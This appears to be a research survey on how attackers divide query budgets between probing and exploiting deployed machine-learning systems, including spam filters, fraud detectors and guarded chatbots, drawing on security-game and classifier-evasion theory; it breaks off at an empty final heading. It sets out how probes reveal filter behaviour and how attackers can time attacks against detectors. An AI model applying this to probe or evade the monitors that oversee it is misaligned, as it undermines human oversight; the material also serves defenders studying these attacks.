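# Trade-offs between reconnaissance and exploitation in staged attacks on deployed machine-learning systems

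## Dividing a limited attack budget between probing and attacking

Many online services use machine-learning systems to protect against misuse. Banks, mail providers and antivirus companies use classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as fraudulent and legitimate, to detect card fraud, spam and malicious files. Guarded language models are a newer target. These are chatbots and agents that developers have trained to refuse certain requests, usually with added filters on inputs and outputs. Both kinds of system attract people who want a particular failure, such as a spam filter delivering their message or a chatbot giving instructions it should withhold.

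An attacker seldom knows beforehand which inputs will work. They can attack at once and accept a high failure rate, or first find out how the system behaves. Probing, or reconnaissance, means interacting with the system to learn how it or its detectors behave, without directly causing harm. The attack phase, or exploitation, consists of interactions meant to achieve the attacker's goal. Both draw on the same attack budget, which is the total of queries, money, accounts, time or tolerated alarms available to the attacker. A query is one input sent to the target and the answer it returns, and each query used for probing leaves one fewer for the attack.

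Academic work on attacks against machine learning has often ignored limits on the attacker's budget. Anish Athalye and two co-authors argued in an influential 2018 paper that it makes little sense to cap an adversary's computing power artificially, because a defence that fails once the attacker tries harder is weak. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, objected that this standard has led researchers to skip straight to exploitation, as if the earlier steps of an attack required no resources. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because queries to someone else's monitored service are expensive and visible to the defender, unlike computation on the attacker's own machine.

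### What a probe can reveal

Most attackers of a deployed system have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. A probe may return only a decision ("blocked") or a numerical score, which is more useful because it also shows how close the input came to the other outcome. Repeated probes can show which categories a classifier uses, roughly what family of model it belongs to, or whether a chatbot's refusals come from the model or from a filter in front of it.

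The attacker can also use the target's answers to train a surrogate model, a copy on which attacks can be tested offline. The surrogate's value depends on its transfer rate, the share of attacks successful on the copy that also work on the target. The number of queries needed to build a copy varies widely. *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain* (Nguyen, 2017) cites experiments published by Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2016, which needed an average of 41 queries to replicate a simple two-class statistical model and 54,100 to replicate a neural network with 20 hidden units perfectly. Nguyen argued that an attacker might be content with a copy that is 90% accurate, which might take far fewer queries. A perfect copy also goes out of date quickly, since security teams retune their models daily. Nguyen did not measure how many queries the less accurate copy would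 save, but it is plausible that early probes tend to reveal more than later ones.

Deployed systems reveal less to attackers than laboratory models do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), co-written by staff of Meta and Norton, describes how Facebook stopped spam at the time. A post had to pass checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, before a model examined its content. A blocked spammer typically could not tell which layer had intervened, and the same post could get different responses on different occasions. Some systems give no direct feedback. A hospital, for example, has no reason to show staff the verdicts of a system that monitors them for improper record access. Eykholt and colleagues note that attack papers rarely explain how an intruder would get feedback in such a setting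 or how long it would take.

### Budgets of different kinds

Researchers usually measure an attack's budget in queries because queries are easy to count, but this leaves out the attacker's working time. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each page still looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They were ranked by the number of evasions and the number of queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, four teams achieved all 70 evasions. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries, the fewest of the four, but finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Another of the four teams used 9,982, apparently because it automated the work.

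The winners had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred. Because the rules penalised probing, the attackers made fewer queries and relied more on time and expertise.

Some queries also use up more of the attacker's budget than others. A flagged query is one that the target's filter marks as bad, which may lead to limits, review or a ban. An attacker who can send ten thousand queries may be able to risk only a handful of flagged ones, in which case the real budget is the number of flags the target tolerates. A stateful detector, which compares each query with earlier ones, can flag even harmless-looking probes if they resemble each other. Other probing costs very little. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, a 2026 paper on language models that break into computers, one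 vulnerability scan costs $0.002 to $0.003, so scanning a thousand machines costs $2 to $3.

### Reconnaissance and staging in MITRE ATLAS

Security practitioners list learning about a target and attacking it as separate steps. The standard reference is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The American non-profit MITRE compiles it from real-world attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems to find weaknesses before others do. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, each a goal of the attacker. In Reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information for planning later operations. AI Attack Staging is a separate tactic that covers preparation. The attacker uses knowledge of the target, and access to it, to tailor the attack, for example by training a surrogate (a "proxy model" in ATLAS) or crafting inputs. Harm to the system itself falls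 under a third tactic, Impact.

In ATLAS, the probing that counts against an attack budget falls under two tactics, Reconnaissance and Attack Staging. Much of Reconnaissance, such as reading a company's research papers or technical blogs, involves no contact with the target and so uses no queries. The entry for Active Scanning distinguishes it from the other Reconnaissance techniques because it probes the victim's system directly. Attack Staging also includes a good deal of probing, such as querying the target repeatedly to train a surrogate. It also includes Verify Attack, a trial run on the live service or on an offline copy, which MITRE describes as hard to detect because it may take very few queries.

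Defenders find the stages hard to separate in practice. According to another entry, an attacker can use ordinary access to a model's query interface to gather information, stage the attack and deliver it. These three uses may look identical in the logs. The stages also overlap in Nguyen's older scheme, which adapted the seven-phase "kill chain" that security analysts use for network intrusions. Reconnaissance came first and action on the real objective last, but attackers still sent probes in several of the phases between.

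### The basic model

Suppose that an attacker has a budget of B interactions, all at the same price, and spends r of them on probes and the remaining B − r on attack attempts. Let p(r) be the chance that a single attempt succeeds after r probes. It is the attack success rate (successful attempts divided by all attempts) that the attacker can expect. The expected number of successes is

S(r) = (B − r) · p(r)

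One more probe has two effects. It removes an attempt, which would have been worth p(r) successes. It also raises the chance of every attempt still to come by p′(r), the slope of the curve, which is worth (B − r) · p′(r) in all. Probing should go on until the gain has shrunk to the size of the loss, at which point

p′(r) / p(r) = 1 / (B − r)

The left side is the proportional improvement in the success rate from one more probe, and the right side is the proportion of the remaining attempts that the probe uses up. With 100 attempts left, a probe has to raise the success rate by at least 1% of its current value to be worthwhile.

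Now assume that p is increasing and concave, meaning that each probe teaches something but less than the one before. S(r) then has a single peak, because its second derivative, (B − r) · p″(r) − 2p′(r), is negative throughout. Whether to probe at all depends on the slope at the start. S′(0) equals B · p′(0) − p(0), so probing pays only if

B > p(0) / p′(0)

The threshold is high for an attacker whose crude attempts already work fairly well, since every probe uses up an attempt that might have succeeded. This fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found when they examined 100 phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain. The pages relied on low-effort visual changes and showed little sign of the sophisticated optimisation common in the research literature. The evidence is indirect, as nobody knows how much those phishers had probed. If crude attempts never succeed, p(0) is zero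 and so is the threshold, because probing gives up no chance of success.

When probes and attempts have different prices, suppose a probe costs c and the budget B is measured in money. The threshold becomes c · p(0) / p′(0). The price of an attempt does not affect the threshold, so only the number of probes the whole budget could buy matters. If a probe costs a fraction of a cent, almost any attacker's budget exceeds the threshold.

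The model fixes r in advance and assumes that the attacker learns only from probes. This is an explore-then-commit plan, in which the attacker learns in one phase and then uses whatever looked best. *RedTWIZ* (2025), a system for attacking language models in a contest, has a similar probing stage before its scored one. An attacker can also decide after each observation whether to probe again or attack now, which is an optimal stopping problem. If the attacker keeps learning from the attacks themselves, the problem becomes a multi-armed bandit, which involves choosing repeatedly among options whose success rates must be learned by trying them.

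### A worked example

Take the curve

p(r) = 0.05 + 0.35 · (1 − e^(−r/100))

Without probing, 5% of attempts succeed. With unlimited probing, the success rate approaches 40%, and the first 100 probes deliver about 63% of the possible improvement. The success rate initially rises by 0.0035 per probe, so the threshold budget for probing is 0.05 / 0.0035, or about 14 interactions. Because an attacker can't make a fraction of a probe, the smallest budget at which a probe is worthwhile is 16. Solving the optimum condition numerically for larger budgets gives the following.

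| Budget B | Best number of probes | Share of budget | Expected successes | Without probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 32% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 36 | 36% | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 206 | 21% | 282 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 444 | 4% | 3,783 | 500 |

The best number of probes keeps rising with the budget, but at large budgets it rises much more slowly than the budget does. Probing's share of the budget climbs from zero at the threshold to a peak of about 36% near B = 125, then falls, because once the success rate is close to its ceiling there is little left to learn, however many attempts remain. The benefit of probing still grows. It doubles the haul at a budget of 100 and raises it more than sevenfold at 10,000, so a large operation has much more reason to probe than a small one.

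A falling share is not peculiar to this curve. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, studied a similar problem in marketing: a firm tries two versions of an advertisement on part of a customer list and sends the better one to everybody else. If N is the size of the list, s the noise in a single customer's response and σ the spread expected in the versions' true averages, the best test group for each version is

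n* = √( (N/4)·(s/σ)² + (¾·(s/σ)²)² ) − ¾·(s/σ)²

For large N this grows with the square root of N. With s/σ = 10, the formula puts about 30 people out of 100 into the two test groups together, 200 out of 1,000 and about 860 out of 10,000. Testing sacrifices less here than probing does for an attacker, because customers in the test still buy things, whereas a probe in the S(r) model earns nothing. In both settings, though, the evidence only has to be good enough to make a choice. The best test is much smaller than one designed to establish a statistically significant difference, because choosing the worse version loses little when the two perform almost equally well. An attacker can likewise stop probing well before being certain which option is best.

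The threshold formula can give the wrong answer when the success curve is not concave. Suppose that the first 99 probes are useless and that the hundredth completes a working surrogate, lifting the success rate from 5% to 40%. The starting slope is then zero, so under the formula probing would not be worthwhile at any budget. In fact, making all 100 probes is better than making none when (B − 100) · 0.40 exceeds B · 0.05, that is, for budgets above about 114. Making between 1 and 99 probes uses up budget without raising the success rate, so an attacker who faces a curve like this should make either all 100 probes or none.

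The model also assumes that what the attacker learns in one attempt helps in the next. Eykholt and colleagues ran a standard black-box attack 100 times against a small image classifier, and it needed an average of 63 queries to cause a misclassification (72 after training meant to harden the classifier). Each run's queries went toward a single image. If the search has to start again for every new input, 1,000 queries yield about 16 evasions of the ordinary classifier, and the success rate does not rise over time.

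### When probing can end the campaign

So far, each probe has only reduced the number of attacks by one. Suppose each probe also carries a 1% chance that the defender notices and shuts down the whole campaign, while the attacks themselves carry no such risk. The attacker then reaches the attack phase with probability 0.99^r, and expected successes become 0.99^r · (B − r) · p(r). For B = 1,000, the best number of probes drops from 206 to about 51, and expected successes drop from 282 to about 108. An attacker who still sent 206 probes would reach the attack phase only one time in eight and would average 36 successes, fewer than the 50 expected with no probing.

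Without this risk, the optimal number of probes would keep rising with the attacker's budget. But each probe risks the entire campaign, and a larger budget means there is more to lose, so the optimal number levels off at about 56. If the risk exceeds roughly 7% per probe, the optimal number is zero at any budget.

The assumption that attacks are safe is a strong one. If every probe and every attempt carries the 1% risk, the best number of probes for B = 1,000 is still about 56, but the expected number of successes falls to 11, compared with 5 without probing. If only attempts carry the risk, as when the attacker learns through innocuous queries and only real attacks can set off the alarm, the attacker does best by spending about 494 interactions, almost half the budget, on probing, and can expect about 40 successes. The attacker's plan therefore depends as much on which interactions the detector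 can catch as on how sensitive it is.

Defenders can also make each probe less informative without changing the risk. If vague or inconsistent responses mean that an attacker needs ten probes to learn what one used to reveal, the threshold in the example rises from 14 interactions to 143. An attacker with a budget of 100 interactions, who used to double their gains by probing, would now do best to attack without probing.

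### How the attacker's goal changes the answer

A spammer or a fraudster wants many successes, and S(r) describes that aim. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer, or one intruder let through, cares about the chance of at least one success, which is

1 − (1 − p(r))^(B − r)

With a budget of 100 and the same curve, the chance of success is already 99.4% without any probing. The best plan, 38 probes, raises it to 99.998%. Probing also saves little effort for an attacker who stops at the first success, who needs an average of 20 interactions without probing and about 19.6 with two or three probes first. With the 1% shutdown risk added, the best plan is not to probe at all, because a single probe adds more risk than the 0.6% chance of failure it is meant to reduce.

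This conclusion depends heavily on attempts succeeding or failing independently, which they often will not. Suppose the 5% means that the attacker's one idea has a 5% chance of working every time and a 95% chance of never working. A hundred attempts then give the attacker no better chance of success than a single attempt would.

For that attacker, the number of attempts is fixed and only p(r) matters, so every spare interaction should go into probing. An immediate attempt has a 5% chance of success, compared with 27% after 99 probes from a budget of 100 interactions and about 40% after 999 from a budget of 1,000. An attack has this structure if its first use reveals it and the defender fixes the vulnerability the same day. Under the 1% shutdown risk, the best plan is 56 probes, which gives an 11% chance of getting through the probing undetected and then succeeding.

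Thus one curve, one budget of 1,000 and one level of risk recommend 51 probes, none, or 56, depending on what the attacker wants.

### Where the curve has to come from

The curve in these examples is hypothetical, chosen because it is easy to work with. The theory does not imply that an attacker's success rate against a real target starts at 5%, levels off at 40%, or makes most of its gains within the first few hundred queries. Those numbers have to come from tests on actual systems. A useful test must report success rates after several different amounts of probing, because a single rate for an attacker who has finished learning does not show how much each additional query helps.

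Even a measured curve applies only to one target at one time. If the defender retrains the model between the probing and the attack, some of what the attacker learned no longer applies. The defender may also have planted a decoy, which is false information or a false target meant to mislead anyone who probes. In that case p(r) can fall as r rises, and the attacker who probed longest may do worse than one who did not probe at all.

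## Airport patrols: when an attacker should stop watching and strike

Research on airport security answers in detail when an attacker should stop learning and act. Los Angeles International Airport has many inbound roads and too few police officers to check them all. Since August 2007, the ARMOR software has helped the airport police choose where to set up checkpoints. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) reports that the police used to alternate checkpoints, so one that was active one day would be inactive the next. Anyone who drove past for a few days could have predicted where the next checkpoint would be.

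ARMOR picks the positions at random instead, but with unequal odds. In an illustration by Pita and colleagues, the police can cover two of three roads, and roads A and B are much more valuable than C. The software might choose A and B together 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. A patient observer could work out that A and B each have a checkpoint on 85% of days and C on 30%, but not where tomorrow's checkpoints will be.

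### Committing to a random schedule

ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. Pita and colleagues give a small example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets more from A than from B whatever the follower does. If both choose at the same time, the follower expects A and picks C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B, the follower's best response is D and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss, the follower's best response is still D and the leader averages 3.5.

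The coin helps the leader only if the follower knows the odds but not the result. A follower who saw the result would answer A with C and B with D, leaving the leader with an average of 2.5, less than from committing to B. Similarly, according to *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), randomising which connections in a computer network to monitor can help the defender only if the attacker has to respond to the odds rather than the result.

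In a security game, the defender moves first by committing to a probability for each patrol pattern, called a mixed strategy. The attacker then picks one target. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's weighted probabilities with equal probabilities for dog patrols of the terminals. On a Friday, three dog units with weighted probabilities scored 1.37, while six units with equal probabilities scored −1.47. These scores are calculated from the model's own payoffs, so they are evidence that the weights matter in the game as specified, but they don't measure whether the airport became safer. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, but Pita and colleagues noted that this was not a controlled experiment.

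### From perfect surveillance to a fixed number of observations

ARMOR and the systems that followed it assumed that the attacker knows exactly how likely the defender is to guard each target. The assumption had some basis, since terrorists do watch their targets before attacking, and it spared the defender from guessing how much they had seen. In some games, the assumption also makes no difference. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that if the attacker can strike only one target, and a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset, the best strategy against an attacker who knows these probabilities is also an equilibrium strategy against one who does not.

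Perfect surveillance is still unrealistic. Watching takes time, delays the attack and risks arrest, and Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, pointed out that many attackers do little of it. An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, gave the attacker a fixed number of observations. In their example, an attacker drives around the airport's entrances on 20 days, notes which ones have checkpoints, and attacks a week later. The attacker starts with a belief about how likely each target is to be guarded, updates it after each observation, then strikes the target that looks best. The defender knows the initial belief and the number of observations but not the dates, so it cannot run a special schedule while the attacker is watching.

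An extra observation can leave the attacker worse off. Suppose a single guard protects two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. An attacker who has looked once always strikes the target that was unguarded. The defender does best by guarding the two almost equally, and loses 0.497 on average. If an attacker looks twice and sees the guard once at each target, the coverage seems equal, so the attacker strikes the slightly more valuable target. A defender who knows this can guard that target about 61% of the time and reduce the average loss to 0.469.

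The 2012 experiments used 100 random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. A defender who assumed perfect surveillance lost 49.3 points relative to the best possible plan when the attacker had made one observation, and 26.2 points when the attacker had made ten. Overestimating the number of observations was safer than underestimating it. A defender who planned for ten lost 8.2 points against an attacker who made five, while a defender who planned for five lost 21.7 against an attacker who made ten. A defender who planned for one and faced ten lost 41.0, more than the 26.2 lost by assuming perfect surveillance.

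Much of the gain probably comes from how slowly these attackers learn. In the default settings, the attacker starts out believing that all targets are covered equally, and this belief carries as much weight as 55 observations. After ten real observations, it still accounts for about 85% of the attacker's estimate. The attacker therefore underestimates how well the most valuable target is guarded, and the defender benefits by guarding it more heavily. An and colleagues also found clear gains with payoffs from the real airport's dog patrols, but they again used a simulated attacker whose initial belief the defender knew.

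### Letting the attacker decide when to stop

A defender can seldom know how many times an attacker has watched the patrols. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker who decides after each observation whether to strike or look again, which makes the attacker's problem one of optimal stopping.

The attacker's initial belief takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. It works like a tally. Each patrol pattern A starts with a count of α_A + 1, and the count goes up by one whenever the attacker sees that pattern. After τ observations, o_A of which showed pattern A, the attacker puts the chance of seeing A next at

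Pr(A | o) = (α_A + o_A + 1) / (Σα + |A| + τ)

o is the record of observations, Σα is the sum of the α values and |A| is the number of patterns. If every α is zero, the attacker initially regards all possible odds as equally plausible. With two patterns, the attacker's belief in each starts at one half, and the first sighting raises the belief in the observed pattern to two thirds.

From these beliefs the attacker can work out how likely each target is to have a guard, and which target offers the highest expected payoff, U(o). Each observation costs λ, in the same units as the payoffs. The cost stands for the harm done by delay, including the growing risk of capture before the attack. Striking now is therefore worth

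W(o) = U(o) − λτ

The value of the whole position, if the attacker behaves optimally from here on, is

V(o) = max{ W(o), Σ_A Pr(A | o) · V(o + A) }

where o + A is the record after one more sighting of pattern A. The first term is the value of striking at once. The second is the average value of looking once more, weighted by how likely the attacker thinks each pattern is. The attacker looks again only if the second term is larger.

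The recursion does not depend on the defender's true odds, because the attacker can use only their own beliefs. A defender who knows α and λ can therefore calculate the attacker's stopping rule in advance and choose the odds that do best against it.

### Why the watching must end

To solve the recursion, the attacker has to work backwards from some last observation, and An and colleagues proved that there is one. The denominator in the belief formula, Σα + |A| + τ, grows by one with every observation, so each new sighting shifts the belief by less than an equally surprising one would have done earlier. One more observation can lower the believed chance that a target has a guard by at most

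1 / (Σα + |A| + τ + 1)

Let M be the largest difference, at any target, between the attacker's payoff from a successful strike and from a failed one. The next observation can then improve the expected payoff by no more than M times this fraction. Its cost is always λ. Setting the two equal and solving for τ gives the cap. The attacker strikes at once when

τ > M/λ − Σα − |A| − 1

Beyond the cap, every further observation is worth less than λ, so no number of them is worth making. The proof has to consider all later observations, not just the next one, because two observations can be worth making together even if the first alone would not change the attacker's choice.

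With M = 10, λ = 0.5, two patrol patterns and α = 0, the cap is 20 − 0 − 2 − 1 = 17. Doubling λ to 1 lowers the cap to 7. Keeping λ at 0.5 and raising both α values to 5 also lowers it to 7, because an attacker with firmer initial views learns less from each sighting.

The cap can be far above the number of observations that a rational attacker makes. An and colleagues warned that it "may not be tight in practice", as a simple case shows. Suppose that one guard protects one of two targets, and that a strike earns 10 at the unguarded target and nothing at the guarded one. Striking blind is worth 5. One look raises the expected payoff to 6.67, a gain of 1.67 for a cost of 0.5. A second look can at most produce a tie between the targets, so it gives the attacker no reason to change plans. Further looks might correct a wrong choice, but even free and perfect information after the first look would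 add only 0.83. Working through the possible sequences shows that the expected gain never covers the cost. The attacker should look once and strike, whether the cap is 17 or 7. The cap shows that surveillance must end, but a defender should not use it to estimate how long surveillance lasts.

### What planning for the stopping rule is worth

The 2013 experiments compared defenders who planned for an attacker with perfect surveillance, one who makes a fixed number of observations, and one who stops optimally. The actual attacker always followed the optimal stopping rule. Most tests used 20 random games with five targets and one guard, rewards between 0 and 10, penalties between −10 and 0, λ = 0.4 and α = 0. The cap averaged 30 in these games.

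The defender who planned for optimal stopping did best at every observation cost from 0.2 to 0.6. The defender who planned for a fixed number of observations came second, and the one who assumed perfect surveillance came last. An and colleagues called the improvement significant but showed it only in graphs, so the ranking is more reliable than any estimate of the improvement's size. They found the same ranking when the defender overestimated λ by up to 0.2, but did not test underestimates, which would have taken too long to compute.

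The attacker's expected payoff changed little with the cost of watching, staying between 5.14 and 5.34 across the same range of λ. This fits the two-target example, in which the attacker learns most of what is useful from the first look.

The simulated attacker behaved exactly as the new method assumes, which biases these results in its favour. The games were also small. The largest had 28 patrol patterns, even with an approximate algorithm, while ARMOR's largest game for dog patrols had 784.

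Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, questioned whether defenders need such methods at all. They studied zero-sum games, in which whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. A defender who prepares for a perfectly informed attacker in such a game can never do worse because the attacker turns out to know less. The defender may miss a chance to exploit the attacker's ignorance, but Blum and colleagues proved that the missed gain is at most of the order of

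√( ln(mdk) / k )

where k is the number of observations, m the number of patrols and d the most targets that one patrol can cover. Payoffs run from −1 to 1.

The guarantee is weak at the airport's scale. For one patrol covering one target, the proof's full bound on the loss is about 0.88 after 20 observations and 0.17 after 1,000. The real loss may be much smaller, but the theorem does not prove that it is for an attacker who watches for three weeks.

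It also does not apply to every security game. Blum and colleagues constructed a security game that is not zero-sum, where the defender's missed gain stays close to one half however long the attacker watches. The standard strategy in this game makes two targets equally attractive to the attacker and relies on the attacker choosing the one the defender prefers. With a finite sample of observations, the attacker's choice depends on chance. The defender can fix this by guarding the preferred target slightly less, so that a well-informed attacker chooses it. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, found the same weakness in most games that are not zero-sum, and a similar remedy. They also found that a leader can gain only a little by misleading the follower.

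An and colleagues' random games were not zero-sum, so their experiments do not contradict the theorem. ARMOR's game was not zero-sum either, because its designers assumed that even a captured attacker might benefit from the publicity. When the defender's losses equal the attacker's gains, assuming perfect surveillance is a safe default. In other games, and against attackers with stubborn beliefs that the defender knows, modeling limited surveillance can be worth the effort.

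### Applying the rule to machine-learning systems

Weighing the benefit of one more observation against its drawbacks also makes sense for online systems, but the numerical cap on observations depends on features of the airport that those systems often lack.

Watching a checkpoint from the road is passive, but an online service logs each query, and its operator can respond while the attacker is still probing. If each suspicious query is more likely than the last to trigger a ban, the penalty per observation, λ, rises as the value of new information falls, and the attacker should stop earlier than the model with constant λ implies.

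The airport attacker also has only one strike. More recent patrolling models, such as *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025), keep this restriction. A spammer has thousands of attempts, and each probe uses up one of them, as in the S(r) model of the previous section. Suppose that the attacker in the two-target example has 1,000 interactions to divide between watching and striking, and that watching has no other drawback. Each observation now uses up one strike, worth at least 5, but improves all the remaining strikes. The argument that gave a cap of 17 now gives a cap of 665. If the attacker survives each strike, watching is unnecessary, because a strike reveals where the guard was as well as an observation does.

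Each observation at the airport reveals the whole patrol pattern, whereas a query reveals a classifier's answer to only one input. The number of possible patterns also matters. With 784 of them, M = 10 and λ = 0.5, the cap is far below zero, so the attacker should strike without looking. This result comes from the initial belief, which treats the patterns as unrelated and so makes any one sighting nearly useless. Real attackers usually know more about how a system is organised. For example, they may expect a spam filter to treat similar messages alike, and can then learn about many inputs from one answer. The Dirichlet model could badly understate the value of their first few probes.

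Online attacks can also follow a probe faster than physical ones. An and colleagues hid each day's patrol from the attacker because, they argued, a physical attack is too complex to launch the moment a gap appears. All the deployed patrol systems relied on the same assumption, according to *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015), although an attacker approaching a target may see whether it is guarded. An online attacker can send the real attack within seconds of a successful probe. A service that switches at random between detectors would have to choose again for every query, or the attacker could learn which detector is active and exploit it before the next change.

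Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, came closer to the online setting. They modelled an intruder moving through a computer network who knows the defender's sensor placements exactly, knows nothing about them, or has a Dirichlet belief based on how often each placement has appeared. They found that a defender who cannot hide the placements can still reduce the disadvantage by influencing what the intruder infers from those frequencies. However, they set the intruder's knowledge in advance, so their model does not address how much reconnaissance an intruder should do.

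### When the target changes

The cap also assumes that the defender's odds stay the same. Suppose a service changes so often that only the last ten observations are informative. With M = 10 and two patterns, a new observation could always be worth up to 10/13, or about 0.77, which is more than a cost of 0.5, so the proof no longer shows that the attacker must stop. Continued watching may still be a poor plan, because every observation adds to the attacker's cost while old knowledge expires. The main question is then how soon to use a known weakness.

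Researchers have studied this question in games of attack timing. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, considered an attacker who already has a way into a computer system and must decide when to use it. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it unused. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it survives being used. The stakes vary from period to period, and the attacker acts whenever they reach a threshold T. The value of this policy is

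V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [ 1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S) ]

where s is the current stakes, G(T) the average gain when the attacker acts, and w the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrated the formula with stakes set by the roll of a die, w = 0.9 and stealth equal to half the persistence. If persistence is 0.1, the attacker should act at once, whatever the stakes. If persistence is 1, the attacker should wait for a roll of at least 4. Greater stealth, by contrast, favours earlier use, because the attacker can expect to use the same weakness again.

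When the stakes never vary, as for a criminal with stolen card details, an attacker does best to act as soon as possible and continue as long as the method works. Most spam and fraud probably fits this pattern. A spammer who finds a gap in a filter has little reason to save it, particularly if the security team retunes the filter every day, as Nguyen described. An attacker who wants to get past a filter on one important occasion has more reason to wait, but only if the gap is likely to last.

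Axelrod and Iliev tested their model on historical cases such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown software flaws that could have been discovered at any time, which favoured early use, and its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The case fits the model, but Axelrod and Iliev estimated the worm's persistence and stealth only loosely and after the fact. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin proposed an alternative with fewer hard-to-measure quantities.

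The defender's behaviour can also give the attacker a reason to wait. *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) models attackers who discover flaws at a rate that changes over time, and a defender who spends less on security when discoveries become rarer. An attacker might save a flaw until spending falls, at the risk that somebody repairs it first. Johnson and colleagues showed that if a share ρ of known flaws disappears in each period, immediate use is an equilibrium as long as the discovery rate never falls below (1 − ρ)² times its level in the period before. With 10% of flaws repaired each month, the discovery rate could fall by up to 19% a month before attackers had any reason to stockpile. Faster repairs therefore make the attacker's knowledge expire sooner and make it riskier to save a flaw for a better moment.

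## Ten datasets and a cloud prediction service: how success grows with probing

An attacker who faces a spam filter or a fraud detector has to learn the boundary between the inputs the classifier accepts and those it rejects, whereas an attacker who watches an airport learns a schedule. Researchers first asked how many probes it takes to learn this boundary, and later measured how the attacker's success grows with the number of probes.

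### Counting the probes behind one good input

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured a classifier's weakness by the number of probes an attacker needs to find a cheap input that it accepts. The cost is whatever the attacker gives up to get past the classifier. A spammer has an ideal message, the one that sells best, and each word they add or disguise makes it sell a little less. If a(x) is the cost of sending message x instead of the ideal one, the classifier's minimal adversarial cost is

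MAC = the smallest a(x) among all messages x that the classifier accepts

The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and knows the costs but not the classifier. Lowd and Meek called a family of classifiers learnable if some method always finds a lowest-cost accepted message with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. When features can take any value, the attacker can efficiently get as close to the minimum cost as they like. When each feature is either present or absent and all changes cost the same, the attacker can efficiently find an accepted message that costs at most twice the minimum.

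Lowd and Meek tried the present-or-absent method on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000, for a simulated spammer who could alter 1,000 words, to 261,000, for one who could alter 23,000. The worst run took almost 6.5 million queries. More than half the time, the resulting message needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible. These counts leave out the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the spammer never found a word that changed the verdict. But Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew the field would need far fewer queries.

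Even 9,000 queries can be worthwhile for one message if the spammer then sends it to millions of people. The spammer in this setting also starts with an accepted message. Probing makes that message a better advertisement, so it raises the value of each success rather than the chance of success. The S(r) model still works if p(r) stands for the average value of an attempt.

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to classifiers that split inputs into two regions, one of which is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear classifiers, as well as anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour. Reconstructing a convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but Nelson and colleagues proved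 that an attacker often does not need to reconstruct it, because most of the boundary is irrelevant to finding the accepted input closest to the one the attacker wants.

Suppose that the rejected region is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to D features. To get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost, an attacker needs at most 2D · L queries, where

L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

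C⁻ is the cost of the accepted input the attacker starts with, and C⁺ is a known lower limit on the minimal cost. With 57 features, C⁻ equal to 100 times C⁺, and ε = 0.1, L is 6 and the attacker needs at most 684 queries. In the worst case, any method needs at least 57.

The picture changes if the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal input. The worst case then requires at least

( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D−2)/2)

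queries, or about 8 × 10²⁰ in the same example. If the attacker will accept twice the minimal cost, this lower bound drops to about 2,700. Modest ambitions can therefore make an impossible search feasible, much as Nguyen suggested for attackers who settle for an imperfect copy.

All these results assume a classifier that stays the same and answers queries about any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker has to send actual emails, and may not know how to write one with the desired features. The bounds also give only the number of queries needed to finish the search, not how well an attacker does after stopping early.

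### Seed, explore, exploit

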